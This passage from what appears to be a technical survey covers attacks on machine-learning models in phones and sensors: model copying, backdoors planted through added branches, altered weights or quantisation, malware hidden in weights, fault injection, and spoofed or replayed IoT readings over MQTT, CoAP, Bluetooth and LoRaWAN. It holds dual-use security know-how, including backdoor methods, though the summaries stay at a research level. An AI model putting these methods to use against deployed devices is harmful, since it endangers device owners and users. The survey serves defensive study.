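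The result also weakens an earlier argument that quantising makes models more robust. In a 2024 study by Costa and Pinto, an attack that estimates gradients from the model's scores cut a full-precision object classifier's accuracy by 63.6 percentage points but did not reduce that of its 8-bit version. The surrogate attack cut accuracy by similar amounts on both, 44.6 points on the full-precision model and 47.3 on the 8-bit one. This suggests that the surrogate attack works because the surrogate has no staircase, which had blocked the earlier attacks. Huckelberry and colleagues instead present their attack as exploiting weaknesses specific to quantised hardware.

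Locking a device's memory protects the model's exact weights but not its behaviour. The device must still accept readings and act on them, so anyone who can supply the readings and see the actions can build an approximate copy. Surrogates of the person detector were right about 70% to 72% of the time, compared with 85.6% for the original, so a competitor would gain little by selling one. An attacker who only wants to craft perturbations doesn't need as accurate a copy.

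The experiment also favors the attacker, because the researchers queried the devices with images from the targets' own training sets. That is reasonable for a person-detecting doorbell, since collections of pictures of people are public, but not for a model trained on private recordings, such as a manufacturer's own measurements of worn-out bearings. The lock therefore protects a model best when outsiders also lack data like its training data.

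### The Flock camera taken from its pole

Copying a device's storage is the most direct way to read out its model. Flock Safety makes roadside cameras that photograph passing vehicles and read their number plates. In *Hackers Stole Flock's Camera Software*, Cox (2026) reported that in September 2026 hackers took a working camera down from above a road and copied nearly all of its storage. The hackers gave the files to 404 Media and, through a nonprofit, to WIRED, and the two outlets analysed them together.

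*"Why just destroy them": Hackers crack open a Flock camera* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the camera runs Android on a processor like those in mid-range phones, with about 20 apps that Flock built. Several sections of its storage were unencrypted, and one contained a key to another section that held much of the camera's recorded video and still images. Much of the most sensitive storage stayed encrypted, and the hackers could not read it. TechSpot's *Hackers stole a Flock camera and found 27,321 video clips* (2026) adds that the readable clips were a second or two long. Logs from about 21 days recorded 1.6 million images of 50,200 vehicles.

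Nobody has established whether the copied data included usable model files. The camera runs software that detects vehicles, plates and people, then selects and crops the useful frames before uploading them. This software makes mistakes typical of a trained model, such as taking bumper stickers for plates. But TechSpot doesn't report that anyone recovered a model file, and the detectors may be in the part that stayed encrypted. Flock appears to read the plates and identify the vehicles on its servers, in which case the model that matters most to the company was never on the camera.

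Because the pipeline was split, the thieves got footage and software from the device but could not reach the model on the server. The case also shows the usual weakness of encryption on an unattended device. The camera must unlock its own storage at every restart with nobody there to type a password, so it must either store the key or fetch it. This camera kept the key in an unencrypted section of the same storage. A separate security chip that uses a key without releasing it would have made copying the storage much less useful.

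Flock responded that removing or tampering with its cameras without permission is illegal. It said that it had received no report through its vulnerability disclosure process and lacked the details to assess the claims. It had faced a similar issue in 2025, when the researcher Jon Gaines took a Flock reader apart and documented flaws that could give an attacker full control of it. Flock accepted those findings but stressed that an attacker would need physical access and that images stay on a camera only briefly after upload. Constantin and TechSpot both report that position. The thousands of recovered clips seem to contradict the claim about brief storage. An attacker does need physical access, but that requirement gives little protection to equipment that stands unguarded beside a road.

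### Protections and the routes they close

Developers can choose from several protections, most of which make at least one of the four routes harder.

| Protection | Route it closes or narrows | Cost | Known limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encrypting the stored model | Static analysis | Keys to manage, and some delay on loading | The device needs the key, and the weights are readable in memory once it has used it |
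| Locking the firmware against reading | Static analysis on microcontrollers | Harder repair and fault-finding | Queries still work |
| Obfuscating the model or the app | Static analysis and decompiling | Extra work at each release, and lower accuracy in some methods | Timing reveals the architecture, and automated tools can run the app's own code |
| Licence checks | Use of the model outside its app | Delays or failures for honest users | The attacker can bypass the check on their own device |
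| Trusted execution environment | Run-time observation | Little protected memory, and slower computation | Side channels and queries |
| Watermarking | None | Extra training, and possibly some accuracy | Helps only after the owner finds a copy |

An earlier survey by Huckelberry and colleagues, which Tsiatsikas and colleagues summarise, found obfuscation and several other strong protections too demanding for microcontrollers. It recommended cheap hardware measures such as firmware locks and secure boot, where the chip starts only software that the manufacturer has signed. These suit a bearing sensor or a thermostat, but the query experiment succeeded without any attempt to read the firmware.

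A trusted execution environment is the strongest of these protections against reading the weights, because the model can stay encrypted everywhere except inside the isolated area. But isolated areas have little memory and usually can't use the phone's fast graphics chip, so a large network runs slowly there or doesn't fit. Researchers have therefore tried to protect only part of the model. Most such designs that Tsiatsikas and colleagues review run some layers inside the isolated area and the rest outside.

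Dividing a model this way creates a new weakness, because the exposed layers help an attacker reconstruct the hidden ones. In a freeze-and-retrain attack, the attacker keeps the exposed layers unchanged and trains replacements for the hidden ones, which takes much less data than training a whole network. If the developer adapted a public model, the attacker can also look up the original versions of the hidden layers.

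Some newer designs try to make the exposed part of a model useless to a thief. TBNet runs one version of the model outside the isolated area and a second version inside. During training, its developers prune the outside version until it is no longer worth stealing and transfer its knowledge to the inside version. Only the final prediction leaves the isolated area. GNNVault divides the model before training. Its developers train the exposed part on public data only, and a small protected part, trained on the private data, corrects the exposed part's results. TSQP, which protects quantised models, leaves the integers $q$ outside and hides the scales $s$, so someone who copies the integers doesn't know the size of the weights they represent.

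All three address the theft of weights. They do much less about someone who submits inputs and records the outputs, since a protected model still has to produce them. Returning only a label, as many small devices already do, would not have stopped Huckelberry and colleagues, who needed only labels. Slowing the device down would lengthen the querying, but a doorbell or a fall detector has to respond quickly. Making the sensor harder to replace, for example by having it authenticate itself to the chip, is probably more useful, because the attacker in that experiment depended on feeding images directly to the processor.

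To watermark a model, the developer trains it to give unusual answers to a few secret inputs or hides a pattern in its weights. If a similar model later appears in a competitor's product, the developer can test for the mark and claim that the competitor copied it. This may help a company that fears piracy, but it does not protect people whose fall detectors or door locks run the model. An attacker can keep the copy on a laptop and use it only to calculate perturbations, which leaves the developer with nothing to test.

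## Altering a model on a device

Someone who has read a model out of a device may also be able to write a changed one back. Model modification is an unauthorized change to how a device turns its readings into decisions, while the readings stay genuine. An attacker who relies on evasion has to alter every reading that matters, but a modified model keeps producing the decisions the attacker wants until someone replaces it.

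A ruined model is easy to notice, because a fall detector that never raises an alarm fails the first time anyone tests it. Most researchers therefore try to plant a backdoor. If $f$ is the original model and $f'$ the altered one, the attacker wants

$$f'(x) = f(x), \qquad f'(x_t) = \hat{y},$$

where $x$ is any ordinary reading, $x_t$ is a reading that contains the trigger, and $\hat{y}$ is the answer the attacker has chosen. Studies report how far accuracy falls on ordinary inputs and the attack success rate, which here is the share of triggered inputs that get the answer $\hat{y}$.

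| Form | What changes | What the attacker must reach |
|---|---|---|
| Replaced file | The whole model | The device's storage, or the app that carries the model |
| Changed weights | Some of the numbers, with the same layers | The same |
| Hidden branch | Extra layers beside the original ones | The same |
| Altered preprocessing | The code that prepares readings | The app's or firmware's code |
| Induced hardware fault | Bits in memory, or a calculation under way | The chip's surroundings, or a program running on the same processor |
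| Malicious update | Any of the above, before delivery | The publisher's systems, its suppliers or the download path |

These forms overlap. For example, changed weights and hidden branches usually reach a device in a replaced file, but they leave different traces in that file.

### A hidden branch beside the original network

Li, Hua and colleagues (2021), in *DeepPayload*, added a backdoor to finished models without retraining them. Their attacker has the compiled model from an app but none of its training data. They attached a second, much smaller network that looks for a trigger in the input, and a few arithmetic operations that choose between two answers:

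$$y = m\,\hat{y} + (1-m)\,f(x).$$

The value $m$ is 1 if the small network detects the trigger and 0 if it does not. This sum works like an "if" statement, which neural networks lack. The original layers run unchanged, so the attacker doesn't need to understand them.

The researchers tested the detector on photographs from 30 people. With the trigger object that worked best, it found 89.3% of the triggers, and 97.4% of its alarms were correct. With a handwritten sign, it found 58.1% of the triggers. Attaching the branch to five public image classifiers added less than 2 milliseconds to each prediction and lowered accuracy on 2,000 ordinary images by 0.9 to 1.4 percentage points.

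The researchers also tried the attack on 116 Android apps that contained models, and 54 of them still ran normally afterwards. One was a payment app with more than 100 million downloads. In a simple face-login app, the altered model identified anyone who held up the trigger as the account's owner. The researchers altered only their own copies of the apps, so to harm someone else, an attacker would have to get the altered model onto that person's phone.

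In *Stealthy Backdoor Attack to Real-world Models in Android Apps*, Wei, Fan and colleagues (2025) reran DeepPayload on four of the same classifiers. Accuracy on the two largest fell by 36.7 and 35.0 points, whereas Li, Hua and colleagues had measured a drop of 0.9 points for each. Wei and colleagues suggest that deeper networks are more sensitive to the added payload. This explanation is hard to reconcile with DeepPayload's design, because the added branch leaves the original layers unchanged and overrides their answer only when the detector fires.

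False alarms are a more likely cause. If they account for the whole loss, the detector fired on over half of the ordinary images when attached to the large networks and on roughly one in ten when attached to the small ones. The attack also succeeded more often on the large networks (87.5% against 68.4%), as expected if the detector fires too easily. The loss of accuracy on ordinary images therefore seems to depend on the quality of the detector, and a poor detector leaves a model that visibly fails.

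*MalModel* (Hua, Bai and colleagues, 2024) uses a similar branch to run malware. Weights usually have more digits than a model needs, so the attack hides a malicious program in the less significant ones. Hiding a 2.09 MB program in a 4.73 MB model lowered accuracy by 0.4% and added 11 milliseconds of delay. When the branch detects its trigger, the app reassembles the program and runs it. In tests, these programs read text messages and took screenshots. The attack worked on 24 of 58 apps from Google Play. VirusTotal, a service that scans files with many antivirus engines, flagged none of them.

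A model file can't run a hidden program on its own, so Hua and colleagues also had to change the app's machine-learning software to extract and start the program. The attack uses the model mainly to hide the program, and the harm doesn't depend on a wrong prediction.

### Changed weights

Anyone who compares the model with the original can see extra layers. Wei and colleagues avoided them in their attack, BARWM, by changing only the weights. They rebuilt a trainable copy of the model from the app's file, collected pictures to match its labels, retrained the copy on a mixture of normal and altered pictures, and converted it back. The trigger is a faint pattern that a separate network computes for each picture, so triggered pictures share no obvious mark.

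The researchers extracted 89 models from 38,387 apps and attacked the 11 whose purpose they understood clearly, including models that recognise traffic signs, banknotes, pneumonia and retinal diseases. Average accuracy on ordinary pictures fell only from 91.22% to 91.15%. On average, 96.38% of triggered pictures got the chosen label, compared with 83.88% for DeepPayload on the same models.

The ordinary-accuracy figure is probably too favorable to the attack. Five of the 11 models scored higher after the attack than before, and the traffic-sign model rose from 96.64% to 99.63%. Retraining had evidently fitted them better to the kind of pictures the researchers had collected, which could mask a loss on the data the developers cared about. On four public classifiers, tested with a standard set of images, accuracy fell by 2.7 to 8.8 percentage points. An attacker using BARWM also needs access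 at two places, first to install the altered model and then to get the pattern into a picture that the model processes.

Huang and colleagues describe TYPHON, a 2026 attack that rebuilds a writable copy of a read-only phone model and calculates new values for selected weights without retraining. The attack can make the model less accurate or add a backdoor. They say the hard part is finding the few weights that control the relevant behaviour among a very large number that affect one another.

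The defensive tool THEMIS also rebuilds a writable copy of the model and calculates new weights without training, but it does so to insert an owner's watermark, which is technically a backdoor planted by the owner. It succeeded on 327 of 403 apps from Google Play, which suggests that the method works on real apps. When label data was missing, it lowered ordinary accuracy by up to 12.76%.

Most earlier attacks on weights used the gradients of the exact model under attack. In *Towards Practical Deployment-Stage Backdoor Attack on Deep Neural Networks*, Qi and colleagues (2022) need only the model's architecture. They overwrite a narrow slice of the network with a ready-made slice that responds to a trigger. They warn that a computer virus could spread this change from device to device.

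### Altered preprocessing

An attacker can make a model give wrong answers without changing its weights or layers, by altering the code that prepares its input. Sang, Huang and colleagues (2023) inserted code into Android apps that changed how the apps resized, rotated or colour-corrected pictures before passing them to the model. Predictions became slower and less accurate. On a watch, the equivalent step puts acceleration and rotation on a common scale. Inspecting only the model file will not reveal this kind of tampering, so a check has to cover the surrounding code as well.

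### Models that arrive already altered

An attacker who supplies a model does not need to touch the device. Ma, Qiu and colleagues (2021) showed in *Quantization Backdoors to Deep Learning Commercial Frameworks* that such an attacker can even supply a model that passes inspection. Developers often download or commission a full-precision model and then quantise it for a small device. In the earlier example with a scale of 0.02, every weight between 0.13 and 0.15 becomes the integer 7, so many different full-precision models become the same quantised one.

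Ma and colleagues used this freedom to hide a backdoor. They trained a model with the backdoor, then retrained it until the backdoor disappeared at full precision but remained in the rounded version. They tested three network designs on three image datasets and converted the models with two standard toolkits, TensorFlow Lite and PyTorch Mobile. Before conversion, the trigger had no effect. Afterwards, the attack success rate was close to 100%, and the models still classified ordinary pictures as usual.

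Four well-known backdoor detection methods found nothing in the full-precision models, and two of them also missed the backdoor in the quantised ones. Google's TensorFlow Lite team confirmed that adjusting the toolkit would not solve the problem, because it comes from rounding itself. Ma and colleagues found a lightweight countermeasure, which is to add a little random noise to the full-precision weights before conversion. The noise pushes some weights into neighbouring rounding intervals, which disrupts the backdoor.

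The update channel gives an attacker the same opportunity after a product has gone on sale. An attacker could break into the publisher's systems. Li, Hua and colleagues note that an attacker could also intercept a model that an app downloads while running, or use another app to replace a model kept in shared storage. In the well-known SolarWinds attack of 2020, which did not involve machine learning, intruders broke into the company's systems and put malicious code into its network-management software before the company signed it. Up to 18,000 customers installed the genuine-looking update.

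### Faults in memory and in the calculation

A running model can change without anyone writing to its file. A well-timed disturbance can flip a bit in memory from 0 to 1 or make a processor skip an instruction. Researchers call this fault injection, and they first used it to break encryption.

The effect of a flipped bit depends on its position. In the example above, flipping the lowest of the eight bits turns a stored 7 into 6, so the weight falls from 0.14 to 0.12 and the model's answers hardly change. Flipping the highest bit turns 7 into −121, and the weight becomes −2.42. If the device stored the same weight as a 32-bit floating-point number, a single flip could raise it to about $5 \times 10^{37}$. This difference helps explain a 2026 finding by Breier and colleagues that 8-bit integer models resist a single fault better than floating-point ones.

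*Triggering Stealthy Feature Map Backdoors via Physical Fault Injection* (Hommes, Dankbaar et al., 2026) reviews 17 earlier studies of physical faults in neural networks, 12 of them on microcontrollers. Lasers are the most precise way to cause these faults, but they require laboratory equipment and a chip with its casing opened. Briefly disturbing the power supply or clock signal leaves the chip intact but requires access to the board. An electromagnetic pulse requires only a probe held close to the chip.

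Fifteen of the 17 studies tested attacks that make a model give wrong answers, and the other two tested attacks that copy the model. In a 2025 study, Lee and colleagues disturbed a Cortex-M4, a common microcontroller core, so that it left a loop early and put every input in the same class. Bhasin and Picek fired pulses at a commercial accelerator stick, and 21% of the pulses caused repeatable errors. Goswami and colleagues corrupted stored weights and reduced accuracy by up to 40%. None of the 17 studies showed an attacker freely choosing which wrong answer the model gave, although attacks in two studies could steer the model towards or away from particular classes.

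Hommes and colleagues let an attacker choose the output label by combining a fault with a backdoor. They first altered a model so that one unusual value inside the network would make it output the chosen label. A pulse aimed at a Cortex-M4 then produced that value during the calculation. The picture contains no trigger, and the model behaves normally unless someone fires the pulse. The attack succeeded 99.2% to 100% of the time on handwritten digits and 95.3% to 100% on small colour photographs, with no loss of ordinary accuracy.

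These rates count only the runs in which the fault produced the intended value, so failed pulses don't lower them. The attacker must also tamper with the model before it ships, practise on an identical board, and later hold a probe near the victim's chip while it is calculating. In the experiments, the board signalled when the calculation began. A commercial product would not give this signal, although Hommes and colleagues say an attacker could work out the timing from side channels.

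Software can also cause faults. *DeepNcode* (2024) describes the Rowhammer attack, in which a program writes to one row of memory so rapidly that bits in a neighbouring row flip. According to *An Overview of Laser Injection against Embedded Neural Network Models* (2021), early bit-flip attacks on 8-bit models were only simulated. Hommes and colleagues cite later attacks on real hardware, including one that planted a backdoor in a full-precision model with a single flip. Quantised models typically need up to 100 flips. Rowhammer works on DRAM, which phones, gateways and servers use as main memory but most small microcontrollers don't have.

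### Whether these attacks matter in practice

Model modification is a serious threat when an attacker can write to the device, the change lasts, nobody notices it, and the model's wrong decisions hurt someone. Each of these conditions holds only in some settings.

The weakest part of this threat is the assumption that an attacker can write to the model. Anyone can modify the model on a phone they own, but a victim's phone normally stops one app from changing another's private files. The attacker would need to persuade the victim to install a modified app or already have malware with unusual privileges on the phone. Huang and colleagues conclude that many attacks on phone models rest on strong assumptions about deployment. They consider it impracticable to insert code by repackaging an app once it is on users' devices, and say the owner could detect the change. Small sensors aren't always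 easier to alter. In their study of microcontrollers, Huckelberry and colleagues assumed that an attacker with temporary physical access might not be able to modify the firmware permanently.

Access is much more plausible when the owner is the attacker. Someone who wants a lower electricity bill has unlimited time with the meter and no victim to deceive. Unattended equipment is the next easiest to reach, as with the roadside camera that hackers took off its pole. The supplier of a model has the easiest access, because the developer installs the altered model for them.

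Whether a change lasts depends on the device. A routine app update overwrites a modified model, and a restart clears a flipped bit from working memory. But Huckelberry and colleagues note that many embedded devices are difficult or impossible to update. On those devices a modification can last for the life of the product, and the manufacturer may have no way to repair it.

Users would probably not notice a loss of one percentage point in accuracy. Antivirus engines look mainly for suspicious code, which is why VirusTotal flagged nothing in the apps altered by DeepPayload or MalModel. But the researchers' claims of stealth depend on nobody having a reference copy, because a developer who compares the file on a device with the released version will find any change at once, even if its purpose remains unclear.

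The most serious objection is that an attacker who controls a device can do harm without a backdoor in its neural network. Whoever can rewrite a smart lock's firmware can make it open on command, and whoever controls a fall detector can switch off its alarm. Known intruders have also worked without such backdoors. Mirai, the malware that took over hundreds of thousands of cameras and routers in 2016, used them to flood websites with traffic, without using their sensor data. The attacker in MalModel likewise wants the phone's messages rather than a wrong prediction.

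An attacker who already controls a device's code does not need to alter its model. Altering the model is more useful to an attacker who can reach only the model, such as a supplier or someone who intercepts a separate download. It can also work on some devices that check their code but treat the model as ordinary data. An attacker may prefer it, too, if the errors should look accidental. An inspector who reads firmware can recognise an instruction to ignore a certain car, but nobody can recognise the same behaviour in a few thousand altered weights. Model modification is therefore a more realistic threat through the supply chain than from an intruder who tampers with an installed device.

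Nearly all the evidence comes from image classifiers. A person can hold an object up to a camera, but the equivalent for a watch would be a particular movement by its wearer, which is of little use to an attacker who isn't wearing the watch.

There is no publicly known case of an intruder altering the model on someone else's sensing device to change its decisions. All the attacks in Huang and colleagues' taxonomy are research demonstrations. Few owners could detect such a change, so the absence of reports is only moderate evidence that it doesn't happen. But a preference among intruders for simpler methods would also explain the absence.

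### How signing, secure boot and attestation work

Research on protecting on-device models has concentrated on theft. Tsiatsikas and colleagues reviewed 71 works and found that about half of the defence papers deal with intellectual property, compared with a quarter of the attack papers. The main protections against modification come from ordinary software security, and they cover a model only if the manufacturer includes it.

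Signing protects a file on its way to the device. The publisher uses a hash function to compute a short fingerprint of the file, which changes if even one bit of the file changes, and signs the fingerprint with a private key. The device, which holds the matching public key, recalculates the fingerprint and accepts the file only if the signature matches. An attacker without the private key can't produce a valid signature for an altered model. On Android, an app's signature covers the models packed inside it, so a modified copy must carry a different signature. Of the 62 apps on which DeepPayload failed, 34 had protections against repackaging, such as checking their own signature. A model that the app downloads later needs its own signature.

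Secure boot repeats the check every time the device starts. The chip contains a small program and a public key (or its fingerprint) that nobody can change after manufacture. That program verifies the next piece of software before running it, which verifies the next, and so on up to the firmware. Changed weights stop the device from starting if the model is part of the verified firmware, but if the model is stored separately and no step verifies it, the device starts normally with the altered model. The device also has to refuse old versions, because an outdated model still has a valid signature. The microcontroller survey that recommended secure boot also found that write protection, which locks parts of the memory against changes, is lightweight enough for such chips.

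A load-time check compares the model's fingerprint with its expected value just before the device uses the model. This catches a file that someone replaced after start-up. Huang and colleagues describe MMGuard, a tool that adds such a check to Android apps automatically. It worked on 37 of 43 apps and lengthened the model's initialisation by 50% to 69%, or 449 milliseconds on average. Because the check runs inside the app, an attacker who can rewrite the app can remove it.

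With remote attestation, a server decides whether to trust the device's software. The server sends the device a fresh random number. A protected part of the chip calculates fingerprints of the installed software and signs them together with the random number, using a key that never leaves the chip. The server compares the fingerprints with those of versions it trusts, and can refuse readings from a device that doesn't match. The random number prevents an attacker from replaying an old, valid response. Offline Model Guard, a design that Huang and colleagues review, sends the encrypted model only after attestation has verified the software in the phone's isolated area.

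| Protection | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Signed files | Changes made on the way to the device | Changes made after installation; a bad model that the publisher signed |
| Secure boot | Altered firmware, preprocessing and models, if the verified part includes them | Changes made since start-up; a bad model that the publisher signed |
| Load-time check | Replaced files, changed weights and hidden branches | Altered preprocessing; an attacker who removes the check |
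| Remote attestation | Any altered software or model that it measures | Whatever it doesn't measure; changes after the measurement |

None of these protections helps against Ma and colleagues' backdoor. The developer downloads the model, converts it and signs the result without knowing about the backdoor, and the device correctly confirms that it has received what the developer sent. The protections also don't help if an intruder has broken into the publisher's systems. A related problem arises when a watch retrains its own model overnight, because the publisher has never seen the new weights and cannot sign them.

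A start-up check misses faults in working memory because they occur after it runs. The device confirms that the stored file's fingerprint matches, then copies the weights into working memory. A bit that flips there later changes the model without changing the file. Attestation also misses these faults if it measures only stored software.

*FooBaR* (2021) states that standard integrity checks on the model in main memory can stop bit-flip backdoors, with the device restoring a clean copy from secure storage when a check fails. Each check takes time and energy, so designers of battery-powered sensors have to choose how often to run one, and a flipped bit can do damage between checks. *DeepNcode* encodes the weights to protect them against bit flips.

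Even constant checks of the weights would miss the pulse that Hommes and colleagues fired, because it changed a value in the middle of a calculation, not a weight. The device could run each calculation twice and compare the answers, which would catch most single pulses but use about twice the energy. Running the calculation twice would not catch an altered weight, because both runs would use it and give the same answer.

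## How lightweight protocols protect a reading, and where they do not

A server can receive a false reading even if the device runs exactly the software its maker signed. On its way to the server, the reading crosses radio links, gateways and brokers. Whether someone can change it there depends on the protocol and on which of its options the designer switched on.

Ordinary web protocols assume more memory and power than many sensors have. In 2014 the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an internet standards body, defined a class of small devices with about 10 KiB of working memory and 100 KiB of storage for code. On a battery-powered sensor, the radio often uses more energy than the processor, so longer messages drain the battery faster. Longer messages are also more likely to get lost. A message too long for one radio frame has to travel in fragments, and losing one fragment loses the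 whole message. *The Constrained Application Protocol (CoAP)* (Shelby, Hartke and Bormann, 2014) specifies a protocol for networks that carry tens of kilobits per second and lose many packets.

### How MQTT and CoAP move a reading

Suppose a sensor in a food warehouse's cold store measures 4.0 °C, and a monitoring service raises an alarm above 8 °C.

With MQTT, the sensor keeps a connection open to the broker over TCP, the internet's standard method for reliable, ordered delivery. It publishes "4.0" to a topic such as "cold/3/temp", to which the monitoring service subscribes. In the current version of MQTT, this message takes 19 bytes, not counting TCP and internet protocol headers. The sensor never connects to the monitoring service and needs no information about it. *Securing MQTT Ecosystem* (Laghari, Li and colleagues, 2024) traces the design to 1999, when engineers at IBM and Arcom wanted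 to reach remote equipment with little code and bandwidth.

CoAP works more like the web. The monitoring service sends a request for the temperature, and the sensor replies. Both messages travel over UDP, which sends single packets without first opening a connection. The header is 4 bytes long, and the whole reply can fit into 9 bytes. The service can also subscribe, so the sensor sends new values without further requests. A proxy often sits between the two to translate CoAP into ordinary web traffic or answer from stored values.

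### Four kinds of protection, and replay

Encryption hides a message from anyone without the key, but does not always stop them from changing it. Many ciphers combine each bit of the message with one secret bit, so an attacker who flips a bit of an encrypted temperature reading flips the same bit of the decrypted one, without needing to know the temperature.

Message authentication lets the receiver detect changes. The sender and receiver share a secret key $K$, and the sender attaches a short tag

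$$t = \mathrm{MAC}_K(n, m),$$

where $m$ is the message and $n$ is a counter. The receiver recalculates the tag and rejects the message if the two differ. Without $K$, an attacker can only guess, and the chance of guessing a 4-byte tag is about one in 4.3 billion. The key is essential. OASIS's *MQTT Version 5.0* (2019), the current MQTT standard, suggests that applications include hash values in their messages to protect their integrity. A plain hash catches accidental damage, but anyone who changes the message can also calculate a new hash for it.

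Client authentication establishes who has connected, usually by a password or certificate, but it doesn't protect later messages unless something ties them to the authenticated connection. In *Testing and assessing the security of the MQTT protocol in IoT environments*, Derkach, Horyn and colleagues (2026) tested attacks on an MQTT broker that required passwords. The broker rejected clients without a password, but messages still travelled unencrypted, and an attacker on the same network could take over an authenticated session and insert false data.

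Authorisation determines what an authenticated client may do. A broker usually applies an access control list, which might allow the sensor in store 3 to publish only to its own temperature topic. Without such a list, a connected light bulb with a valid password could also publish temperature readings to that topic.

TLS, the protocol behind secure websites, encrypts and authenticates messages, and it authenticates the server. It can also authenticate the client if the client has a certificate. It doesn't control which clients may publish to which topic. Some TLS configurations omit encryption but keep the integrity check, and OASIS advises against these where privacy matters. A cold-store temperature needs little secrecy, so such a configuration could protect it well enough.

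None of these measures necessarily stops replay, in which an attacker records a genuine message and sends it again later. If the store warms to 12 °C, an attacker can resend yesterday's "4.0", and its tag will still be valid. The usual defence is the counter $n$. The receiver keeps the highest value it has accepted and rejects any message whose value is not higher. TLS numbers its messages this way within each connection. Its UDP version, DTLS, can do the same, although DTLS 1.2 makes the replay check optional.

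MQTT's "exactly once" delivery setting and the message numbers CoAP uses to detect duplicates guard against accidental repetition on an unreliable network, but they don't prevent replay. An attacker can give an old message a new number if the number isn't authenticated.

A counter also doesn't reveal delay. If an attacker holds back a genuine message and releases it an hour later, before any newer one has arrived, the message will pass the check. To catch this, the sensor can include the time of measurement in the authenticated message, and the service can raise an alarm when readings stop arriving.

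### What is built in, optional or left to the application

MQTT makes almost all of its security features optional. Its connection message has fields for a user name and a password, but a broker may accept clients without either. The standard's security chapter is only guidance and leaves the implementer responsible for choosing suitable protections. It recommends that brokers restrict which topics a client can publish to and consider limiting very broad subscriptions. A client that relies on basic password authentication cannot check that it has reached the real broker, but TLS certificates make that check possible. Other organisations can make these options compulsory. For example, oneM2M, a partnership that writes standards for communication between machines, requires TLS between MQTT clients and the server, with each side authenticating the other.

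CoAP has four security modes. The first, NoSec, provides no protocol-level protection, so security depends on keeping attackers off the network. The other three use DTLS and differ in how devices authenticate each other: by keys installed in advance, by public keys without certificates, or by certificates. Every implementation must support NoSec and public keys without certificates, but an operator may still choose NoSec. CoAP has no authorisation mechanism of its own. The specification says operators should give each device a list of the others it may connect to.

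Bluetooth Low Energy carries readings over the few metres from a wearable to a phone. The wearable offers each kind of measurement as a separate field, which the phone can read or ask to have updated. The Bluetooth specification includes encryption, a 4-byte tag on each packet and a packet counter, but these normally start only once the devices have paired. The manufacturer decides for each field whether a phone must pair before using it. Without encryption, a packet has only a checksum against radio errors. Since version 4.2, published in 2014, devices have been able to agree on a key that an eavesdropper cannot work out. However, the simplest pairing method, "Just Works", does not detect an attacker who sits between the two devices while they pair, and devices without a screen or keypad often have to use it. Bluetooth's protection always ends at the phone, and after that the security of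 the readings depends on how the app forwards them.

LoRaWAN serves sensors that send a few bytes over several kilometres, such as water meters or thermometers in remote stores. At its slowest settings, a message can carry only 11 bytes in the United States and 51 in Europe. Unlike the other three protocols, it makes security compulsory. Gateways pass each message to a network server, which forwards it to the customer's application server. In the widely used version 1.0, the device attaches a 4-byte tag and a counter, which the network server checks. It encrypts the reading with a second key that only the device and the application server need. The network operator therefore cannot see the reading, but the tag does not protect it beyond the network server. The LoRaWAN 1.1 specification acknowledges that a malicious network server could alter the encrypted data, but it treats that server as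 trusted and leaves protection against such changes to the application.

| Protocol | Always active | Optional | Left to the application or operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| MQTT | None | Passwords, TLS, client certificates, topic permissions | Integrity from publisher to subscriber, and replay through the broker |
| CoAP | None | DTLS, or end-to-end protection with OSCORE (described below) | Authorisation |
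| Bluetooth Low Energy | Checksum against radio errors | Pairing, which brings encryption, tags and counters | Everything beyond the phone |
| LoRaWAN | Encryption, tags and counters | How the device obtains its keys | Integrity between the network server and the application |

### Protection by hop and from end to end

TLS protects a single connection. When the sensor's message reaches the broker, the broker decrypts it, reads the topic and forwards the contents over a second connection. Even if both connections use TLS, the broker holds the unprotected reading in between. Anyone relying on TLS alone must therefore trust every machine where one connection ends and another begins.

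CoAP proxies pose the same problem. *Object Security for Constrained RESTful Environments (OSCORE)* (Selander, Mattsson and colleagues, 2019) states that a proxy terminating DTLS can read or change any part of a message, and can insert, delete or reorder messages. OSCORE protects each message rather than the connection. The sensor and the application derive their keys from a shared secret. The sensor encrypts and authenticates the reading and the sensitive parts of the header, leaving visible only what the proxy needs to forward the message.

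Selander and colleagues illustrate OSCORE's protection with a client that subscribes to a blood-sugar sensor through a proxy. The sensor first reports 220 mg/dl and later 180. The proxy forwards both messages, but their content is encrypted and placeholders replace their real codes. The messages also carry sequence numbers, so if the proxy resent the 220 after the 180, the client would reject it as older. OSCORE also ties each response to its request, so a proxy cannot pass off the response to one request as the response to another.

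Proxies still need to read some information. The draft standard *OSCORE-capable Proxies* (Tiloca and Höglund, 2026) proposes a second layer of OSCORE between the device and the proxy, so that outsiders see less. MQTT has no standard equivalent of OSCORE, so a developer who wants end-to-end protection has to add tags or signatures to the message contents, which the broker passes on without interpreting.

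### One cold-store reading under four arrangements

In the first three arrangements, the sensor sends a reading of 4.0 °C through an MQTT broker to the monitoring service. In the fourth, the sensor uses CoAP, and a proxy replaces the broker.

| Arrangement | Who could alter the reading unnoticed |
|---|---|
| No protection | Anyone on the warehouse network or along the route; any client that can reach the broker; the broker's operator |
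| TLS to the broker | Any client that the broker accepts; the broker's operator |
| TLS with topic-level access control | Any client allowed to publish to that topic; anyone who can edit the access list; the broker's operator |
| Authentication from sensor to application | Anyone who has obtained the key |

Under all four arrangements, anyone who controls the sensor's software or the monitoring service could also alter the reading, as could someone who puts an ice pack against the sensor.

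Without protection, an attacker can alter readings in transit without having to break any security. Sousa, Venâncio and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *Security Analysis of a Communication Protocol*, using a simulated smart home whose air conditioner switched on above 24 °C. They altered a temperature on its way to the broker, and the dashboard showed 999.9 °C instead of 24.56 °C. A person would question that number, but the protocol would also have delivered a false 23 °C, which is below the threshold. Derkach and colleagues also altered readings in transit on an unprotected broker. Adding only a password stops casual intruders from connecting directly, but it doesn't stop attackers along the route. Sousa and colleagues guessed a four-character password in about an hour because the broker set no limit on attempts.

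TLS prevents people along the route from reading or changing a reading, provided that the sensor checks the broker's certificate. Without that check, the sensor could make an encrypted connection to an impostor. When Derkach and colleagues required both TLS and client certificates, their attackers could intercept traffic but could not read or change it. The monitoring service also needs a protected connection to the broker, since TLS between the sensor and the broker does not cover it. Other authorised clients remain a risk. OASIS notes that a client connected to a broker effectively trusts every other client that may publish on the same topics. Without topic permissions, every device, app and contractor with an account may publish on them.

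Topic-level access control reduces this group to the sensor and any client with overlapping permissions. The main difficulty is writing the access list correctly. *Experimental Evaluation of MQTT Authentication Mechanisms* (2026) scored authorisation as successful in 97 of 100 trials with a narrow list and in 78 with the default settings. It attributes much of the risk to wildcards, which let one rule or subscription cover many topics. A wildcard in a publishing rule can let a client falsify readings, while one in a subscription only exposes them.

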